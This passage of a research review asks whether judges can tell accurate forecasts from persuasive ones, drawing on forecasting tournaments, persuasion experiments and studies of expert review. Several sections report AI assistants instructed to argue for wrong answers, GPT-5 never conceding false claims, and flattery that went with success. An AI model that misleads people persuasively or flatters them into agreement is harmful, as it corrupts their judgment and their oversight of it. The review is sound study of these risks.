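Schwartz and colleagues had found much the same in an earlier analysis of rationales from that season. Length alone predicted ratings at 0.59. Judges revised their own forecasts more often after reading highly rated rationales (r = 0.45), but ratings had almost no relation to whether those revisions improved accuracy (r = 0.01). This last measure is noisy because, for many rationales, it depends on a single reader's revision.

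### Would more judges help?

Individual judges often disagreed. Karvetski and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.24 among pairs of judges who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, "above 3" and "3 or below", pairs agreed 69% of the time, and kappa fell to 0.12.

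This looks like a reason to recruit more judges, but the tournament already had about 11 for each rationale. The ratings of two individual judges correlated at 0.33 on average. If that figure is typical, the formula for averages above gives

(11 × 0.33) / (1 + 10 × 0.33) = 0.84,

so about 84% of the variation in average ratings reflects opinions that the judges share. Removing the rest by adding an unlimited number of judges would raise the correlation with accuracy from 0.07 to only about 0.08.

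Most of the problem, then, is systematic error, including a shared taste for long, factual rationales.

A low rating was also a modest sign of poor accuracy, but the difference between a good rating and an excellent one was almost uninformative. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by rating. Forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.10 on average, and those in the third-lowest by 0.05. Within the middle three groups, and within the top three, higher ratings did not go with significantly better accuracy. The markers had a similar weakness, but they were more discriminating than the ratings at the bottom and still distinguished slightly among the better forecasts.

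### A second test with different results

The second collection comes from Team Dynamics, a Forecasting Research Institute experiment in which more than 3,000 people forecast 24 questions. The outcomes became known in the summer of 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ends, so its training data could not have included them.

These questions asked about quantities. For each, forecasters gave three numbers, which they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The penalty for each number is its distance from the outcome, multiplied by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 respectively if the outcome is higher than the number, or by 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 if it is lower. Someone who answers 90, 100 and 110 when the outcome is 120 gets penalties of 7.5, 10 and 7.5, for an average of about 8.3. Because the quantities had different units, Karvetski and colleagues ranked the forecasts on each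 question from least to most accurate.

Later in the experiment, participants rated from 1 to 5 how helpful each other's rationales were in updating their own forecasts. The researchers used 42,809 rationales with at least three ratings each and applied the marker formula from the first tournament without refitting it.

| Collection | What was assessed | Number | Correlation of human ratings with accuracy | Correlation of markers with accuracy |
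|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, season 4 | Single forecasts | 5,190 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| ACE, season 4 | Forecasters | 141 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Team Dynamics | Single forecasts | 42,809 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Team Dynamics | Forecasters | 2,221 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

This time the judges slightly outperformed the markers on single forecasts, but the markers did clearly better on forecasters. The judges' ratings picked out the worst forecasts and also separated good ones from better ones.

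Length and factual content were again the two features most strongly correlated with ratings, at 0.53 and 0.43. A formula fitted to the first tournament's ratings predicted the new ones with a correlation of 0.54, even though the judges, questions and instructions were all different. The preference for length is therefore probably not specific to one group of judges or one checklist.

It is unclear why the ratings did better on single forecasts. One conjecture is that the instructions mattered. A judge with a checklist may reward a writer for displaying the right techniques, while a judge who is about to revise a forecast has a reason to care whether the argument is sound. But the ACE scale also mentioned usefulness, so the instructions may have differed less than this explanation suggests.

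The type of question could matter too. A rationale about a quantity often quotes the latest figure and a recent trend, which the judge can check and which largely reveal the forecast. A numerical outcome is also more informative than a yes or no because it shows how far off each forecast was. That should help any method of assessment, but the markers did worse here than in ACE. They were at a disadvantage because the researchers had fitted the formula to yes-or-no questions.

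Selection may have made the ACE judges' task harder. According to Schwartz and colleagues, writers chose which of their rationales to flag as potentially useful to others, and only those went to the judges. The rated rationales averaged 133 words, against 60 in the main sample. If flagging filtered out many of the weakest rationales, the judges saw fewer of the cases that judges are best at spotting.

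The difference could also be partly due to chance. The 42,809 forecasts concern only 24 outcomes, so a few surprises could have changed which kinds of rationale looked good. The ACE sample has more questions, but 87 is still not many. The correlation between ratings and the accuracy of single forecasts seems to be positive and small, and to vary in size with the setting.

### Better rationales without better forecasts

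These results are all correlations, so they don't show that writing a better rationale makes a forecast more accurate. Two randomised experiments within ACE suggest that one can improve without the other.

The organisers of one tournament trained some forecasters in probability, and Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group wrote longer rationales, averaging 43 words against 29, with more facts and more statistical reasoning. Judges reward most of these features. Yet the two groups' accuracy was almost identical, at −0.12 and −0.13 on the season measure. Other analyses of the tournament have found that training improved accuracy, so this is weak evidence against training. But it does show that rationales can improve noticeably without forecasts becoming more accurate.

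Chang and colleagues ran the second experiment, in which 1,850 people knew from the start how the organisers would evaluate them. Some were scored only on accuracy and others only on their process. Half of the process score came from judges' ratings of their rationales, and the rest came from behaviour such as how often they forecast and how many links they included. The process group's combined forecasts were less accurate, averaging 0.33 compared with the accuracy group's 0.28 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The groups also received different feedback, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing for judges. The accuracy group got a score whenever a question resolved, while the process group had to wait until the end of the season for detailed accuracy scores.

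Judges can assess only the written rationale, which may also be a poor record of how its writer reached the forecast. People leave out what they find hard to put into words, and some decide on a number first and look for reasons afterwards.

All the writers in these studies were human, and people need time to write a long, well-sourced rationale. That may be why rationale length had some connection with skill when forecasters were compared with one another. A language model can produce such a rationale in minutes for almost any probability, so there is little reason to expect the same connection among AI forecasters.

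## Experiments on whether accurate forecasts persuade

Persuasion experiments measure how far a forecast or an adviser changes a judge's mind, and once the question resolves, researchers can also check whether the change helped. If the judge moves from q₁ to q₂ and the outcome is y, the judge's Brier score improves by

(q₁ − y)² − (q₂ − y)².

If a judge ignores everyone or believes everyone, their judgments give no information about which forecasts are accurate. In experiments, people have come close to both extremes.

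In *Do People Listen to Cassandra?*, named after the prophetess of Greek myth who was always right but never believed, Shemesh, Gamoran and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion and accuracy in geopolitical forecasts. They note that superforecasters, and methods such as averaging, can produce more accurate forecasts, but that accuracy alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Three of them had already worked on a geopolitical forecasting contest that produced 1,530 predictions with written rationales. In that work, Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues (2024) trained a program to predict which forecasts would prove correct, using other people's evaluations of the forecasts, the forecasters' psychological traits and the language of their rationales.

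A forecast that people take seriously may still not make them better informed. In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed voters real forecasts of the 2022 French presidential election. The forecasts changed voters' expectations, but whether they improved them depended on how the researchers presented the numbers.

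### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an unusually long attempt to get forecasters to persuade one another. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

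This lack of movement is surprising if both sides were weighing evidence impartially. Suppose one person puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1% and another at 9%, and each considers the other an equally good forecaster. Both should end up near 5%. If neither moves, each is treating the other's disagreement as almost no evidence.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and that they did so more freely on distant questions because they were less likely to be embarrassed by the outcome. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. These results fit the explanation but are not conclusive, because someone who sincerely believes that the danger is decades away would also give extreme long-run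 forecasts and ordinary short-run ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

Neither side was more accurate on the tournament questions that have resolved, so the tournament isn't a clear case of people refusing to listen to better forecasters. Because both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology, moving towards the other side's forecasts would have done little good on those subjects. Three years of near-term results are weak evidence about which side is right about the rest of the century.

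The tournament shows how persuasion can fail as a measure of forecasting quality. If the organisers had ranked participants by how much they changed the other side's views, almost everyone would have scored near zero, however good their forecasts were.

### Confidence as a sign of expertise

A judge who can't check a forecast may take the forecaster's apparent confidence as a sign of expertise, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It applies to numbers as well as tone. People tend to trust a forecaster more for giving an event a high probability, because they infer that the forecaster is confident and has studied the question in depth. They make this inference even though a high probability can be restated as a low one, since a 90% chance that one basketball team will win is the same forecast as a 10% chance that its opponent will.

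In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that the effect of an adviser's confidence depends on whether people can check the adviser's accuracy. In their first experiment, people learned how accurate the advisers were, and rated confident but inaccurate advisers low on credibility. In the second, this information was costly or unavailable, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Confidence also made people less interested in buying an adviser's record.

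A little feedback may not be enough to expose overconfidence. Suppose two advisers forecast events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and one always says 70% while the other always says 95%. Whenever an event happens, the overconfident adviser gets the better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.09. The overconfident adviser therefore has a 70% chance of being ahead after one event. That chance falls to 17% after five events and 11% after twenty.

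When people don't know an adviser's track record, they may rely on the adviser's status instead. Önkal and colleagues (2017) call trust based on status "presumed credibility", and distinguish it from the "experienced credibility" that comes from a track record. They cite an old suggestion by the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong that people will pay large sums for forecasts from anyone labelled an expert, even if the forecasts are poor.

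The confidence heuristic can be reasonable. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that confidence roughly matched accuracy in a three-year tournament with thousands of forecasters, so a judge would have had some justification for trusting the more confident ones. But those forecasters had a reason not to exaggerate, because the organisers were scoring them against outcomes. Confidence is likely to be a worse guide to accuracy when forecasters do better by impressing the judge.

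People also don't always penalize an adviser for admitting uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people numerical forecasts from an adviser, sometimes with a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the answer). In all but one of the studies that tested this, people were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, although not every difference was statistically significant. People may take an interval as a sign of competence, since an adviser has to know a subject fairly well to say how uncertain a forecast is.

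Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference between reflective thinkers and others disappeared when the situation allowed a high degree of certainty. Moderate confidence is the more sensible sign to look for on most long-range questions, but a judge who rewards it is still rewarding how a forecaster sounds, and forecasters can learn to sound moderate as easily as they can learn to sound sure.

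### How bad advice can improve forecasts

A researcher can change an AI adviser's confidence without changing the underlying model. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues did this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), which appeared in a journal the following year. In November 2023, they asked people six questions with numerical answers, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Participants could consult an AI assistant as they worked, and 991 of them remained in the analysis.

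The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three assistants. Two used GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. The researchers instructed one of these to follow the practices of superforecasters, and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group got an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast. All of these models are now far out of date, but we can still learn something from the design about how people use advice.

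When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants for forecasts directly, the overconfident assistant was less accurate than the superforecasting assistant on all six questions. Its forecast of the number of migrants was nearly six times the true number, while the superforecasting assistant's was 20% too high. Yet people who used the overconfident assistant had 28% less error on average than the control group, and people who used the superforecasting assistant had 24% less. The difference between those two groups could easily have been chance.

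One question, about Bitcoin's "hash rate" (a measure of the computing power behind the currency), had a large effect on this result. Many people seem to have answered with something closer to Bitcoin's price. Users of the overconfident assistant did this less often and gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. The table shows the results with and without this question. Errors are in units of the spread within the control group, and lower is better.

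| Measure of error | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Using medians, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Using medians, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the better assistant helped more, though the overconfident assistant's group still beat the control group on average. But when Schoenegger, Park and colleagues used medians to test each group's accuracy as a crowd (last row), the overconfident assistant's group did almost twice as badly as the control group. The researchers had not planned to leave out the Bitcoin question, so both results without it are tentative.

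An assistant's advice can lower the average error while raising the median error. Suppose the true number is 100 and the assistant says 150. Someone with no idea guesses 1,000, then moves halfway to the assistant's answer, to 575, which cuts their error from 900 to 475. Someone with a good idea guesses 110 and moves halfway, to 130, which triples their error from 10 to 30. Wild guesses have a large effect on the average, so the assistant seems helpful by that measure. The median mostly reflects people with sensible guesses, whom the assistant made less accurate. Bad advice can therefore reduce random error while adding systematic error.

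An adviser can therefore be persuasive, improve its users' average accuracy, and still be a poor forecaster. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, worked with an AI system, so the experiment didn't test whether either assistant was better than none.

### Persuaders who argue for an assigned answer

A more direct test of whether persuasion depends on truth is to assign the persuader a side at random. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,242 people in the United States. Some took a ten-question quiz alone. Others took it while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The best quiz takers and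 the most successful human persuaders could win £10, twice the basic payment.

People who worked alone got 70% of the questions right. This rose to 82% when the AI argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, moving accuracy to 78% and 62% respectively. The AI's arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy at least as much as its arguments for right answers raised it.

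Since right and wrong arguments were about equally common, people who talked to the AI answered correctly about 69% of the time overall, no more often than those who worked alone. But their confidence averaged 79%, compared with 67% for those who worked alone.

About a third of the questions were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks than on the day of the quiz. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the researchers told persuaders how things had changed over the previous two weeks and had them argue that the trend would or would not continue. The trend continued on 14 of the 18 questions.

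Comparing the published averages with and without these questions gives an estimate of how persuasion differed for forecasts. On factual questions, people ended up with the AI's answer about 94% of the time when it was right and 40% when it was wrong. On forecasts, they ended up with it about 78% of the time when the AI argued for the trend and 57% when it argued against. The forecast figures are approximate, and arguing against the trend was sometimes correct. Still, the comparison suggests that people can often resist a wrong answer when they know the fact, but have less knowledge to rely on when the question is about the future.

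### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

In four experiments, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to discount a source that keeps misleading them (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*). Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

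In the first four conversations, the researchers had the assistant always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for a wrong one with others. In three of the experiments, some participants had an assistant that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how often the participant gave in. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

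| Experiment | Participant's view before the fifth conversation | Correct answers shown? | Gave in to an assistant that had always been right | Gave in to an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to distrust the bad assistant, though not completely, while people who got none trusted both assistants about equally. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance. The first two experiments took place at different times with different people, but the third assigned feedback at random and confirmed the pattern.

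These results only partly match the theoretical model of source reputation described earlier, in which people who get no feedback lose trust in a source that contradicts them. Jones and colleagues balanced the first four conversations so that both assistants agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. Participants therefore could not use agreement as a clue and had to judge the assistant by its arguments, but they did not learn enough from them.

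True claims had only a limited advantage. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the assistant's record could not explain the result, and found that people gave in 81% of the time when the AI was right and 71% when it was wrong. The gap was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their answers beforehand and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. Most of this difference came from people who were harder to persuade because they were both confident and correct.

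Even when people were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. People who claimed expertise in the subject were no harder to mislead than others, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

Conversation seemed to help true answers persuade. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer. These hints were less persuasive than conversations, and true hints persuaded no better than false ones. When participants could question the assistant, true answers were more persuasive than false ones. A false position may be harder to defend in detail, but the experiments can't rule out that the AI argued better for the answers it would have given anyway.

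None of the questions was a forecast, and participants had no money at stake. The truth would probably have a smaller advantage with forecasts, since a judge is less likely to be both confident and correct about something that hasn't happened yet. Judges of long-range forecasts also lack the feedback that did the most to correct people's trust.

### Explanations and reliance

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a good explanation helps people tell which individual predictions to trust. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether people earned more than a certain amount. Participants had to judge from incomplete information, as forecasters do, although the researchers already had the answers.

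All participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, while others also got explanations in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Participants learned the correct answer after each of their 20 decisions.

Explanations did not make people measurably more accurate, but neutral explanations made them follow the AI more often than the prediction alone did. There was weaker evidence that somewhat persuasive explanations had the same effect. Extremely persuasive language did not increase reliance further and may have put people off. The extra reliance seems to have come largely from cases where the AI was wrong. People were still more likely to follow right predictions than wrong ones, but the explanations seem to have made them less discerning.

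Relying more on an AI that is usually right didn't improve accuracy, which may be because the expected gain is small. Suppose an explanation makes people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which is probably too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The gain shrinks or disappears if explanations increase reliance more when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

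This is a problem for anyone who wants to use persuasion to measure accuracy. People can become more accurate by following a good source more often, even if they cannot tell which of its forecasts are good. The judges' accuracy would then rise because of the source's quality, and they might revise their estimates further only because of how the forecasts were written.

### Preferring advice and using it

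A judge's preference for one forecaster over another may not predict whose advice the judge will follow. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) report in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict if and how it is used* that people's stated preferences for human or algorithmic forecasts are a poor guide to what they do with the forecasts they get.

The forecast a judge prefers can differ from the one that changes the judge's mind more, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose the judge thinks an event has a 40% chance, and sees one forecast of 35% and another of 10%. The judge prefers the first and trusts it completely, so it moves the judge 5 points, to 35%. If the judge gives the second only a quarter of that weight, it would still move the judge 7.5 points, to 32.5%, so a study of persuasion would favour the second forecaster even though the judge prefers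 the first.

People's ratings of an assistant can also differ from how much it persuades them, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments the ratings were often the better guide to its accuracy. In the first experiment, people gave the assistant that was always wrong a reliability score of 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its answer in the last conversation. In the second, people received no feedback but correctly estimated that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one. They still followed both equally often.

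The same participants were poor at working out why an assistant was wrong. They considered an honest mistake about as likely as an instruction to mislead, even though the researchers had instructed the AI to argue for false answers.

### Persuasive skill

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These tasks did not involve forecasting, but a system that can win a debate on an assigned side can presumably also write a convincing rationale for an assigned probability.

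More persuasive advisers might gain less from making true claims. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people took advice either from GPT-5 or from another participant. When human advisers disagreed with them in the final conversation, they persuaded them 65% of the time with a true claim and 33% with a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. GPT-5's smaller gap could be due to chance, but human advisers did seem to struggle to persuade people of false claims, especially ones the advisers had thought were false.

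The truth's advantage may also depend partly on AI systems conceding when they are wrong. On the questions that all four experiments shared, GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in the first three, admitted the right answer in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a false claim. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, and it made misleading statements more often when it argued for a false answer. An AI that never concedes is more persuasive and gives the judge one less clue that its answer is wrong.

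Jones and colleagues found that flattery was most closely associated with success. Participants were more likely to end up agreeing when the AI praised them in its opening message, even after the researchers controlled for how participants had begun the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement.

Suppose a forecasting system moves judges by an average of 10 points when its forecast is better than theirs and 8 points when it is worse. Its developer then improves the system's writing, and the averages rise to 20 and 18. The system is now about twice as persuasive, but its forecasts are no more accurate, and the judges are no better at telling which forecasts to believe.

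## Expert verdicts checked against later outcomes

A more direct way to measure judges' foresight is to record their verdicts and compare them with later outcomes. In the tournaments, judges rated other people's reasoning, and their ratings could have correlated weakly with accuracy because some good forecasters explained themselves badly. That problem doesn't arise when judges predict for themselves which of two projects will do better, since any mistake is their own.

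A comparison of expert verdicts with later outcomes is fair only if it includes the projects the experts disliked, which is rare outside experiments. A grant committee that funds its favourite proposals learns how those turned out, but never how the rejected ones would have done. If the funded projects disappoint, the committee can't tell whether it chose badly or had no better proposals to choose from. Its verdicts also affect the outcomes, because funding helps projects succeed.

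### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided both problems by paying researchers to carry out ideas regardless of how the ideas had been rated. The ideas came from the team's earlier study, in which human experts and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed projects in natural language processing. Other experts scored the proposals without knowing which came from the AI, and gave the AI ideas higher scores.

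For the follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, again without revealing the source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, with four or five reviews for each project.

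| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ideas by 1.17 points. After the experiments, the human ideas scored 0.66 points higher. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

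There is better evidence that the AI ideas lost the advantage reviewers first saw in them than that they were actually worse than the human ideas. When Si and colleagues gave each idea a single average score, the AI ideas led significantly on every measure before the ideas were carried out, but no difference was significant afterwards (p-values ranged from 0.175 to 0.586). When they counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas were significantly ahead afterwards on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The first analysis is safer because several reviews of one paper are not independent evidence about AI or human ideas in general.

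Reviewers also showed little sign of being able to predict which ideas within each group would do well. For effectiveness, the scores of proposals and the resulting papers correlated at 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ones. For excitement among AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so proposals with higher scores tended to get lower scores as papers. But with 24 ideas, a correlation weaker than about 0.40 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. The scores are also noisy. If half the variation in each set were noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only 0.2. The study therefore can't rule out that reviewers were moderately able to predict how individual ideas would do.

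On average, the reviewers' expectations about effectiveness were almost exactly right for human ideas but 1.9 points too high for AI ideas. This difference is much better evidence of a systematic error. More reviewers of the same kind would only have made the AI ideas' lead look more certain.

### Why the reviewers were too optimistic

Many reviewers had scored the proposals on the assumption that they would work, so their scores left out the chance of failure. One wrote of an AI idea that its success was "pretty hard to predict". The reviewer thought it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might well turn out to be useless. After the experiments, reviewers could see, for example, that an elaborate method for making a model more empathetic did little better than a basic request for empathy.

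The finished papers also revealed weaknesses that reviewers had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals, including missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. Some problems appeared only when someone tried to do the work. For example, one AI proposal relied partly on a dataset that did not exist.

Another AI proposal planned to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer singled this out as something that could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made such substitutions to save time and money in six of the AI projects and none of the human ones. The substitutions explain only a small part of the result, because the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas'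 scores when Si and colleagues left those six projects out.

The text of a proposal may be a poor guide to how well the idea will do when tested. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, report a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair had one version that researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. In ten pairs, an assessment of the final text alone favoured the untested rewrite. Those assessments were not necessarily wrong, because nobody knows how the rewrites would have done.

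The outcome in Si and colleagues' study is another set of reviews. Effectiveness is the measure closest to a real outcome, since the reviewers scored it from experimental results. Novelty should hardly depend on results, yet the AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a point while those of the human ideas did not fall. Perhaps the AI ideas had sounded newer than they were, and a full paper made this easier to see. Or perhaps disappointing results lowered the reviewers' opinion of the whole paper, in which case the falls in excitement and overall quality partly reflect the same disappointment. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, so other kinds of research might give different results.

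*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) checks expert predictions against benchmark results instead of reviews. Its 25 experts saw pairs of research ideas and predicted which would perform better. On ideas in natural language processing, an AI system that combined a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding papers chose correctly 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a large margin. The outcomes were therefore partly predictable, and the experts missed some of the available information. The system was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, an advantage few reviewers have. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results can also outperform frontier models at this task, which suggests that practice with known outcomes matters more here than general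 ability.

### Predicting which ventures would raise money

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) checked forecasts against the money that projects raised, an outcome that needs no reviewers. They used 30 American technology projects that were still raising funds on Kickstarter, a website where the public backs proposed products. All the projects had launched after the training data of the AI models in the study ended. Over three days in the autumn of 2025, people and models predicted which projects would raise the most, using 500-word summaries that left out each project's name and how much it had raised so far. The researchers registered the predictions before the fundraising closed.

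The AI models compared the projects two at a time. Thirty projects make 435 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders, for 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won. A group of 346 people with management experience split the same 870 comparisons, about three each, to produce one collective ranking. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with professional experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting, each ranked all 30 projects on camera without AI.

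Csaszar and colleagues measured accuracy with a rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the projects with the actual order. The investors scored 0.04, 0.36 and 0.45, and the managers 0.19. The best AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor and 56% for the managers.

Chance alone would very rarely produce a lead as large as Gemini's over the managers (p = 0.001), but would more often produce one as large as its lead over the best investor (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models tested on only 30 projects, so its score probably includes some luck. In a second sample of 26 projects, which had no human judges, correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini was still among the strongest models.

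### Could these people have recognised the best model?

Csaszar and colleagues published how closely each ranking agreed with every other, but did not ask the managers or investors to judge the AI models. Judges tend to favour the forecast nearest their own beliefs, so the agreement figures suggest which model each manager or investor would have chosen.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro (accuracy 0.74) | Agreement with Llama 3.1 70B (accuracy 0.45) | Agreement with Grok 4 Fast, non-reasoning (accuracy 0.25) |
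|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Middle investor | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

On this basis, the managers would have ranked Gemini last of the three models, below even Grok, whose accuracy could easily have been chance. The two better investors would have ranked all three correctly, although both were much less accurate than Gemini. Their margins are small enough to be luck, but their rankings illustrate that a judge can recognise a better forecaster than themselves.

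The managers' low accuracy doesn't fully explain their mistake. If their errors had been unrelated to the models' errors, their agreement with each model would have been roughly the product of the two accuracies, or 0.14 for Gemini and 0.09 for Llama. The difference would have been small, but it would have put the models in the right order. Their actual agreement with Llama was 0.81, so the managers and Llama must have shared many mistakes. Perhaps both favored products that sound appealing in a summary.

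A manager who looked at individual predictions would have had the same difficulty. When Gemini and the managers disagreed about a pair, exactly one of them was right. If their errors were independent, Gemini alone was right on 0.79 × 0.44 = 35% of all pairs, and the managers alone were right on 0.21 × 0.56 = 12%. Gemini would therefore have been right in about three-quarters of the disagreements, but the managers would have thought Gemini was wrong in all of them.

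The managers did much better at finding the biggest successes. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% of the actual top five's total, compared with about 50% for the best investor's choices and 19% for a random selection. Most of their errors must have been about the order of mediocre projects, which matters little to an investor. Llama did at least as well as Gemini by this measure, so the managers' preference for Llama would have been reasonable for someone looking for big winners. Their preference for Grok would still have been a mistake, since its top five raised only 42% of the actual top five's total. But these percentages depend on very few projects. The largest raised nearly $482,000, about 40% of the top five's total.

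Whether judges have enough foresight therefore depends on what they are judging. People who can spot an exceptional project could still be useless for ranking ordinary ones.

### Thorough legal reasoning and wrong predictions

An expert who can't predict the outcome might still assess the reasoning behind a prediction. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, using freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of each case and had it write a legal assessment and predict whether the Court would find a violation.

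Three senior law students then rated 60 of these assessments, covering 22 cases. The Court's test has four steps: whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed it to, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. The students rated how comprehensively the AI addressed each step on a scale of 1 to 5, with 0 for a step it left out.

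Their ratings had almost no relation to whether the AI's prediction was right (r = 0.08, p = 0.55). Assessments that led to correct predictions received an average rating of 4.27, compared with 4.20 for those that led to wrong ones. In the ACE tournament, the correlation between judges' ratings and the accuracy of single forecasts was similar, at 0.07.

The sample is too small to show that the true correlation is zero. Even if the 60 assessments were independent, the data would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, and they weren't independent, because several concerned the same case. Only about a fifth of the predictions were wrong, and the ratings were mostly 4s and 5s. With so little variation in either, a correlation would be hard to detect.

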